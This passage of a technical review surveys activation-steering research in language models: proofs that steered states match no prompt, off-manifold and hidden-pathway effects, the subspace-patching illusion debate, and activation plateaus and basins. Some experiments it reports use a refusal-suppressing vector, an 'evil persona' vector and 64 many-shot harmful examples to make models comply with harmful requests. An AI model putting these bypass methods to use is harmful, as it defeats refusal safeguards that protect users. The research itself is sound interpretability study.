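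where Θ stands for the model's parameters, r is the first prompt's state just before the researcher adds the steering vector v, and r′ is the second prompt's natural state. The two states coincide only where g is zero.

The function g is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set so small that a random draw lands in it with probability 0. For example, the sine function has infinitely many zeros, but a number drawn from a bell curve has probability 0 of being one of them. To rule out the first case, Mishra and colleagues construct a setting in which the two states differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability of matching any of them is also 0.

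The proof that steered states do not match natural ones applies to random steering vectors and to vectors computed as a difference of means. An adversary could design a vector that matches a natural state exactly at one token, but the steered state would almost surely not match one at the next.

The proof assumes that the model's multilayer perceptrons use a smooth activation function such as GELU, and that its parameters start from an ordinary random draw and go through a finite number of training steps. To extend the result to trained models, the team relies on a 2025 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. For a difference of means, each set must have at least two prompts, the prompts must vary in length, and no position may hold the same token throughout a set. Prompts in a chat template break that last condition as written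 because they all begin with the same tokens, although tokens shared by both sets may cancel in the difference. The proof also treats activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers store them with finite precision.

Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. They mainly used a search algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. With natural activations, the search recovered the original prompts. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt.

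The team then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Steering had moved the state away from its starting point without bringing it near the state for any other prompt of that length.

Longer prompts did no better at matching the steered activations. The team put up to 64 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

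### How much the theorem rules out

Prompts are discrete, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and nearly all states between those points are unreachable. Even a random change of one billionth would almost surely make a state unreachable, though later layers would probably not respond noticeably. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish a drastic intervention from a trivial one.

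Under the theorem's standard, a state that differs from the exact one only by a rounding error would also usually count as unreachable. Processing several prompts in one batch introduces such errors, so Mishra and colleagues could not require exact matches in most of their searches. They accepted a token if its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the runner-up's.

Being unreachable is different from being off-manifold in any of the three senses, because a steered state can match no prompt and still lie inside the flat subspace, close to the curve of natural states, and in a region of high density. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered states are to natural ones. Although their proof does not imply large displacements, their measurements suggest that the two steering vectors they tested push states much further than a rounding error,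 since the steered states were far from the natural states for all candidate tokens.

The theorem also concerns internal states, not behaviour. The Llama model complied with harmful requests both after steering and after seeing 64 examples, though its activations were quite different in the two cases. So making a model misbehave by steering does not show whether a prompt could do the same.

### Measured departures from natural activity

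A more useful test measures how far an intervention moves activations from the natural ones. Grant and colleagues begin with a geometric argument about coordinate patching, which copies some coordinates of one natural state into another. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Copying the second state's second coordinate into the first state gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% more than the radius.

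If natural states fill the disc evenly, about nine in ten random patches stay inside it, but patching enough pairs of states will eventually produce one outside. Grant and colleagues prove that patches always stay inside a set only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Among convex sets, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition. Natural activity doesn't form such a box, because units vary together.

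They then tested three common methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between two average activations. Another passes activations through a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search, learns a subspace of the activations. It is trained so that copying the part of the activations in that subspace from one run to another makes the model answer as a hypothesis predicts.

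The team used the earth mover's distance to compare the edited states with natural ones. This measure treats each set of vectors as a pile of earth and finds the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

In the autoencoder experiment, the team encoded and rebuilt each activation without changing any features, and the reconstruction error alone shifted the distribution. An experimenter who clamps a feature and feeds the rebuilt vector into the model adds that error to the intended change.

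These distances weight every direction equally, including those that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues therefore do not treat a large distance as proof that a method is invalid.

### Departures without consequences

A departure is harmless to a layer's computation if it falls in the null space of the layer's weights, so that W(h + v) = Wh. If a unit adds its two inputs, for instance, changing them by (1, −1) leaves the sum alone. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything that happens after the intervention. If ψ stands for all the later layers, the behavioural null space contains every v for which

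ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for all x in a chosen set of states.

The later layers may also ignore a change because they use only part of the information in a coordinate. Suppose two coordinates rise together, so that (1, 1) and (3, 3) both occur naturally, and the later layers use only the sign of the second. Copying the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally. The output does not change, because the second coordinate is still positive.

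Whether such a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the adding unit, the total stayed the same but each input's contribution changed. A researcher could therefore safely make claims about the output, but not about how much the first input normally contributes. Some researchers deliberately push activity along a suspected null direction to check that doing so has no effect.

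Grant and colleagues propose an approximate test for cases in which only the output matters. The researcher fits a flat subspace through the natural states nearest to the edited one, and treats the part of the edited state outside that subspace as the departure. The researcher then adds this departure to many natural states and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The test's reliability depends on how varied those states are.

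### A correct answer through a silent unit

The harmful case involves a hidden pathway, which only the intervention activates. Grant and colleagues demonstrate it in a circuit with four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to either class-B state should move it into class A.

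| State | Inputs | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B case 1 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B case 2 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

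Both class-B states flip to A and score the same as natural class-A states. In case 1, the flip goes only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In case 2, it goes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A input.

Averaging causes the problem in case 1. Half of class B has h₄ = 1, so the mean difference subtracts 0.5 from h₄. The case-1 state starts at h₄ = 0, and the subtraction takes it to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally. Unit 3 subtracts h₄, so the negative value switches it on. Ordinary difference-of-means steering carries the same risk because it also adds one average vector to every state.

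As a remedy, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. In case 1, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the flip disappears. They take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural set.

But the projected state is not a natural class-A state either. It lies halfway between the two natural states, and the circuit doesn't classify it as A. The projection also sends case 2 to the same point, which undoes a flip that went through a naturally active unit. A flip that vanishes after projection is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway. The mixture region can also contain unnatural states, such as the middle of a circle when the natural states lie only on its edge. Projecting onto the natural set's actual shape would require a much better description of that set. Comparing the active units directly,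 which the team also recommends, separates the two cases correctly.

### A change that appears only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also stay harmless in one context and alter the output in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit with a context value c, which might come from elsewhere in the network, and three output scores:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

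B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie between A and B goes to A. In the edited case-1 state, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the output is A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above 0.75. In natural states, unit 3 is silent, so C scores only c − 1 and cannot win unless c exceeds 1.25. If c = 1, every natural state therefore gives A or B, but the edited state gives C.

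An experimenter who tested the intervention only with c = 0.5 would see the intended answer every time. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is impossible for a language model, but testing varied prompts can catch the common ones. Likewise, the claim that a push lies in the behavioural null space holds only for the contexts tested.

### The dispute over subspace patching

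Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can give the expected output even though the model does not normally use that subspace. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

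The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two hidden states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along that direction because their first units differ. The patch spreads this difference over the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the number. The state has also left the natural line, on which the second unit is always 0.

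For a real case, they gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone. The model should answer "Mary". They patched in information about the order of the names from another sentence to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it on average.

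| Patched activity, layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multilayer perceptron | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one learned direction inside the perceptron removed almost half of the preference, even though replacing the whole perceptron had no useful effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part, which cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but they present subspace patching with the residual-stream direction as a success, supported by other evidence about how the model solves the task.

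Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the disputed direction. They regard such effects as real facts about a network's geometry and would count well-supported examples as evidence of latent causal structure.

They also argued that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit is clearly the right answer, but part of its direction lies in the null space of the output weights. They calculated that without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

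This counterexample depends on a scaling choice. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, but patching along a direction requires length 1. Rescaled to that length, the remaining part restores the full output of 5. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the rescaled test cannot detect the illusion in this network. The counterexample therefore reveals a weakness in the test, though not quite the one they intended to show.

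Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The perceptron direction flipped only about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell, but a drop in that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the preference without changing the answer. They had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such shifts together would flip the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return one particular answer.

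Later work made part of the disagreement measurable. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned patch with a patch of the entire state at the same place, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are

whole state: w·Δ

one direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

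With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it leaves out a part of the change that would have lowered the output by 0.207. With w = (0, 1), the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This second case has the form of the illusion because the halfway direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one.

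In six small models, intervening on directions found by distributed alignment search had significantly larger effects than intervening on the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole state did not. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the entire input.

Much of the excess comes from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger shift towards the target answer. Just before the output, directions trained this way typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far as swapping the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the natural effect, their effect was typically within about 3% of it.

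However, their comparison measures the size of an effect, and a direction can produce an effect of the right size for the wrong reason. In the copying network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorsed has a larger effect than its whole-state patch (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces, but not whether the rest should be called an illusion.

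Even a whole-state patch is not perfectly natural when it covers only some tokens, because it mixes vectors from two sentences, though each vector is natural on its own. In one model, Pythia-410m, copying the complete states of two words moved the answer about 120% as far as replacing the whole sentence. This is relevant to the prediction that a natural state can fail to work as expected among tokens that don't fit it, although here the mixture made the expected effect larger and did not disrupt it.

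Even a small patch can cause these problems. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state would, so limiting the length of a push would not rule out hidden pathways.

### Training interventions to stay closer

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how distributed alignment search learns its subspace. For each edited state ĥ, they collect natural states that already have the intended combination of properties and average them into a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance from this target and rewards pointing the same way:

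L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In the language model, they added this loss to the usual objective, which rewards correct behaviour. When the added loss had a small weight, the earth mover's distance fell and the edited model gave the intended answers as often as before.

Another version of the loss covers only the directions found to matter and does not reward behaviour. The test used artificial data with ten classes arranged in a grid along two meaningful dimensions, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Divergence along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the new one. Both methods gave the intended output more than 99% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in divergence.

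The lower divergence was also associated with better transfer. The team learned the subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. Because the runs came from three training methods, other differences between the methods may account for some of this relationship.

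The target has the same weakness as the projection, because an average of natural states may not be natural. In the four-input circuit, the average class-A state scores zero. Averaging was safe in the artificial task because each class formed a single cloud. If a language model represents a property in several separate ways, the loss could pull edited states into the gap between them. To use the loss, researchers must also know which properties matter and find natural examples of each combination of them. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

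### From the right output to a mechanism

If an edited state produces the right behaviour, the later layers can turn that state into that behaviour. This may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, provided that the effect survives in varied contexts and the text remains fluent. But it doesn't follow that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way. In the four-input circuit, for example, we cannot tell from the output alone whether the flip went through unit 1 or unit 3.

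A hidden pathway can drive a specific, predictable change without playing any part in natural behaviour. This qualifies what Jazayeri and Afraz concluded from successful off-manifold stimulation of brains.

How an experimenter chooses an intervention affects how much its success proves. In their experiments on motion perception, Newsome and colleagues used the neurons' tuning to predict how stimulation would bias judgments of motion. They did not search for a pattern of current that gave the desired answer. Distributed alignment search looks for an intervention that gives the desired answer, so its success is weaker evidence about the natural mechanism.

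A difference of means avoids that problem because it comes from the activations alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, swapping activity along such a direction has about the same effect as swapping the whole state. Their measurements don't cover steering, which adds a fixed vector whatever the starting state. The hidden pathway in the four-input circuit came from adding this kind of vector. To attribute a steered behaviour to the model's normal mechanism, a researcher would also have to show that the units responsible are active when the model produces the behaviour without steering, and that disabling them in those cases weakens it.

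## How later layers absorb or redirect a displaced activation

The layers after an edit can shrink the displacement, enlarge it or change its direction. Several teams have measured this by displacing activations in controlled steps and following them through the model.

### Activation plateaus

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions without changing their length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started instead from a random vector, drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

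Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from the theory of superposition, which holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature faintly activates others. A model could filter out these false signals with units that respond only above a threshold. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along any one feature direction, so it would stay below such a threshold, while a push of length 1 along the feature itself might cross it. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledged that the plateaus might instead arise because GPT-2 behaves oddly when it starts from a vector unlike any it normally produces.

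In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word and took each pair's activations, A and B, after the first layer. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final vector moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the final vector stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, then stayed close to the second's. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts share one.

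The later layers largely undo the displacement before the jump, but after it they carry the activation most of the way to the other prompt's output. The same flattening therefore absorbs a small push and increases the effect of a larger one.

Plateaus result from training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, randomly initialised models gave almost straight curves. The jumps became sharper as training progressed and as model size rose from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later researchers measured plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

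Small changes do not always fade, however. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) tracked rounding errors through the model. In the early layers, these errors either died out completely or grew rapidly, and the threshold depended on the input. An activation close to a boundary may have almost no plateau in some directions.

### Where the resistance comes from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result after every layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them, so the model damped an early displacement more than a late one.

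Holding the output of every multilayer perceptron constant along the path made the plateaus disappear, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so they do not seem to depend on this rescaling step, which can erase differences between prompts after a very large push.

Layers also oppose one another on ordinary text, without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average was about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, this means the second layer removes a fifth of what the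 first one added.

This opposition depends directly on the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled what a layer had written, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. To find out which directions the next layer opposed, they calculated its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. From the symmetric part of this matrix they obtained directions with eigenvalues λ. A small push Δ along one of these directions contributes roughly

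(1 + λ)Δ

along that direction after the layer. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the push, and 0.5 means that it enlarges the push by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues for the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output clustered around these two values.

Suppose a push has a component of 2 along one direction of each kind. After the next layer, the components are 0 and 3. The push has lengthened slightly, from 2.83 to 3, and turned by 45 degrees. A researcher who tracked only the first direction would conclude that the model had absorbed the push.

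Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this idea. They also suggest that steering may need to be strong to overcome this opposition. The opposition cannot explain every plateau, because GPT-2 has clear plateaus and is one of the two model families where they did not find it.

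### What happens to a steering vector

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked steering vectors through Llama 3.1 8B. Over the later layers, the component along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially, and the direction of the whole residual stream moved closer to its direction without steering. The change in direction is weaker evidence of recovery, because residual-stream vectors usually grow from layer to layer, so a push that stayed the same size would also shrink relative to the rest of the vector.

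Attention passed information about the push to other tokens before later layers removed most of the push at its original location. The researchers steered one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked the model which one it was. When they steered at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the steered sentence.

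Two other studies found similar fading. In *Stories in Space* (2026), linear probes estimated happiness from a model's activations. The effect of steering towards happiness at one layer disappeared from these estimates a few layers later, but the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. It shifted the model's internal estimate of how far this process had advanced. The final layers removed most of a shift made early in the network, but extreme shifts left a lasting difference. Both studies relied on probes, so they show recovery only in what the probes measured, not in the whole activation.

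A push can fail even when it produces a natural activation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the last token's activation. As a reference, they copied in the last token's activations from a prompt with the correct answers, at one layer and every layer after it.

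| Edit to the last token | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural activation may have failed because the earlier tokens still held the shuffled examples, and attention kept bringing that information back. That explanation would support the prediction that a natural activation can fail when it does not fit the surrounding tokens. But the information that defines the task may also have been in several places, or the model may have assembled it in later layers, so the test does not settle why the activation failed.

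### Which directions get through

Later layers cannot dampen every change equally, or the model could not use its own features. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write down the state after each move in a series. They then edited the activation at one written state, using the average difference between two states within a 16-dimensional subspace. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With edits in random subspaces of the same dimension, it did so only about 2% of the time. Small edits can therefore change later computation if they follow directions that the later layers use.

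Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus are shortest along feature directions. They rotated activations towards one direction, then another, then mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation had to go before the later layers' response crossed a threshold. Let s₁ and s₂ be the components of a push along the two directions, and t₁ and t₂ the amounts needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone. They fitted the equation

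(s₁/t₁)ᵖ + (s₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

to the points where the threshold was crossed. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as either pure direction, once the two have been put on the same scale. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a longer push, so the pure directions are special.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts matched on a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
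| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between unmatched prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The matched-prompt result also held in five other models. But a pure direction has only a modest advantage. An even mixture of two directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, or about 6% longer when p is 2.42. In a small network whose true features the researchers knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they turned the test directions away from those features. If the directions tested in language models only approximate the true features, the advantage there may be larger than measured.

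Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that plateaus might arise because natural activations lie on a lower-dimensional manifold and later layers return slightly displaced activations to it, rather than because those layers correct individual features. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how the layers transform the space around an activation, not just when the output changes.

### Mapping basins with a circle

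Heimersheim took part in all four of the plateau studies above. Finlayson and colleagues, a separate team, examined the space around activations with what they call a spherical probe. It starts from an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it, and traces the circle

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and x̂ is its direction. At 0 degrees the circle passes through x, at 90 degrees it points along u, and at 180 degrees it reaches −x. Every point has the same length, so the probe tests changes of direction without also testing changes of size.

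The team then passed every point through one or more layers, f, which turned the circle into a new curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of this curve, ‖dη/dθ‖, is how far the output moves per unit change in angle. If one degree of rotation moves the output by 0.02 near the activation but by 0.2 near 90 degrees, the layers compress the space near the activation relative to the space farther away. A basin is a region of low speed between regions of higher speed. Natural activations lay in such basins, with the speed peaking at about 90 degrees on either side.

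Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much the layers lengthened each vector. Around a natural activation there was a wide region of modest growth, and the activation itself often lay at a small peak within it. They compared this with three kinds of synthetic activation:

- vectors with random directions but natural lengths
- vectors made by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations
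- random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the natural mean and covariance

The Gaussian vectors are the hardest to tell apart from natural activations. On average, both are equally far from the mean in Mahalanobis distance, so a test based on that distance would not distinguish them. But the layers affect them differently. The Gaussian vectors fell inside the region of modest growth but not on the small peak, and many layers shortened them.

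The team measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Natural against Gaussian activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in length, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Growth in length, worst layer tested | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
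| Barrier between two activations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

The range of 0.965 to 0.997 in the first row covers only the best layer in each model. In the worst layers, growth separated the two groups little better than chance in Llama and no better than chance in Qwen. The high scores in many layers still show that natural activations have structure beyond their mean and covariance.

In the last row, the probe passed through pairs of activations. The speed rose sharply between two natural activations, forming a barrier that separated their basins, while two synthetic activations usually shared one basin. This difference appeared only after several layers, not in the speed across a single layer, which fits the earlier finding that plateaus sharpen with depth.

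When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at one layer of Llama, the activations' growth in length gradually approached the natural rate over the following layers. Vectors with random directions moved almost immediately into the region of modest growth, and shuffled ones eventually reached the small peak. The researchers interpret this as a correction spread over many layers. However, this is only indirect evidence that the activations return to the natural set, because a vector can grow at the natural rate without resembling the activation for any real prompt.

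### Steering into a basin

In this picture, steering works when it carries an activation over a barrier into the basin for the desired behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, using the difference between its mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. Probes showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English basin was the largest. Activations from each language lay in that language's basin.

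A fixed steering vector turns different activations by different angles. Suppose the vector has length 10 and is at right angles to two activations, one of length 10 and one of length 20. It turns the first by 45 degrees and the second by only 27. If the Chinese basin extends from 42 to 60 degrees for both, no single steering strength puts both activations inside it. At the original strength, the second activation falls short, and the later layers may pull it back towards English. Doubling the strength turns the second by 45 degrees but the first by 63, which is past the far edge of the basin.

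The basin-seeking method sets a separate strength for each token. It traces the speed in the English-to-Chinese direction and moves the activation to the deepest minimum beyond its current basin, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin is in the opposite direction, which often happens when the output is already Chinese, it does not steer. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, it finds no other basin and uses a fixed strength.

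Finlayson and colleagues compared this method with the unscaled vector, the fixed strength that worked best on 1,000 English Wikipedia tokens, and the best possible strength for each token, chosen after seeing the results. They tested 10,000 new Wikipedia tokens, and 10,000 from other web pages to see whether the methods worked outside the distribution used for tuning. The table gives the share of tokens for which the model's most likely next token was Chinese, and the share for which it was clearly not Chinese. Tokens such as punctuation belong to neither group.

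| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.23% | 58.61% | 17.16% | 18.74% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.07% | 74.81% | 11.18% | 8.18% |
| Basin-seeking | 69.10% | 77.94% | 10.55% | 6.61% |
| Best possible | 79.13% | 82.36% | 4.43% | 3.92% |

The total probability on Chinese tokens followed the same order. On Wikipedia, it rose from 61.63% at the untuned strength to 69.49%, 70.69% and then 73.19% at the best possible strength, while the probability on non-Chinese tokens fell from 20.10% to 13.82%, 12.81% and 9.39%. On other pages, the probability on Chinese tokens rose from 63.82% to 77.62%, 79.49% and 80.32%, and the probability on non-Chinese tokens fell from 21.48% to 10.43%, 9.17% and 7.66%.

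With the tuned fixed strength, 11.18% of Wikipedia tokens still led to a non-Chinese prediction. The best-possible row shows that choosing the best strength for each token would have removed about 60% of these failures. The rest were mostly unfinished words, which the model completed in English at any strength. The table does not separate the avoidable failures into undershooting and overshooting.

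Basin-seeking raised the share of Chinese predictions on Wikipedia by 1.03 percentage points over the tuned strength, while the best possible strength would have raised it by 11.06. On other pages, basin-seeking raised the share by 3.13 points out of a possible 7.55. The larger gain outside Wikipedia suggests that the position of a basin transfers better than a strength tuned on one kind of text.

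It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the basins themselves, because none of the four methods turned every activation by the same angle. A fixed angle would have corrected for differences in activation length without searching for basins. If it worked equally well, the result would be weaker evidence that steering has to reach a basin.

The test also checks only the script of one predicted token, not whether the model goes on to write sensible Chinese, so it measures preference much better than utility. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and all its steering experiments used Llama models. In some of the probe experiments, the team removed all the preceding text except a marker at the beginning, to isolate the multilayer perceptrons. The growth patterns were similar with the text left in, but the team did not check every result this way.

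### Compression without correction

Compression draws nearby activations together, but not necessarily in the right place. If a push carries an activation from the English basin into the Chinese one, the later layers stabilise Chinese just as they would have stabilised English. To demonstrate correction, a researcher would have to show that a displaced activation returns towards the state the original prompt would have produced. Measuring the spread of synthetic activations cannot test this, because they have no original prompt.

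Apparent repairs can also come from parts of the model that were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true. They varied the signal from these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is its natural value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

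E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the undisturbed model, the component contributes −2, so it opposes the correct answer. If a researcher removes the signal, its contribution rises to 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases and detects no error, even though it appears to compensate for the damage.

Of the 81 later components that the intervention could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the responses at values between them reasonably well. The study covers one true-or-false task in four models, but it suggests a simple alternative explanation to active repair. Motor cortex likewise recovers after a flash of light through its ordinary balance of excitation and inhibition, without needing an error detector.

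Shih and colleagues tested more directly whether a steered activation settles into a new state. They added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Early subtraction removed the effect, which should have survived if the activation had settled quickly. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors of the same size also began to affect the answer. This is evidence against rapid capture by a new basin, at least for the tasks they studied, but it does not rule it out, because subtracting such a long vector could itself push the activation back across the barrier.

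## How stronger steering turns control into breakdown

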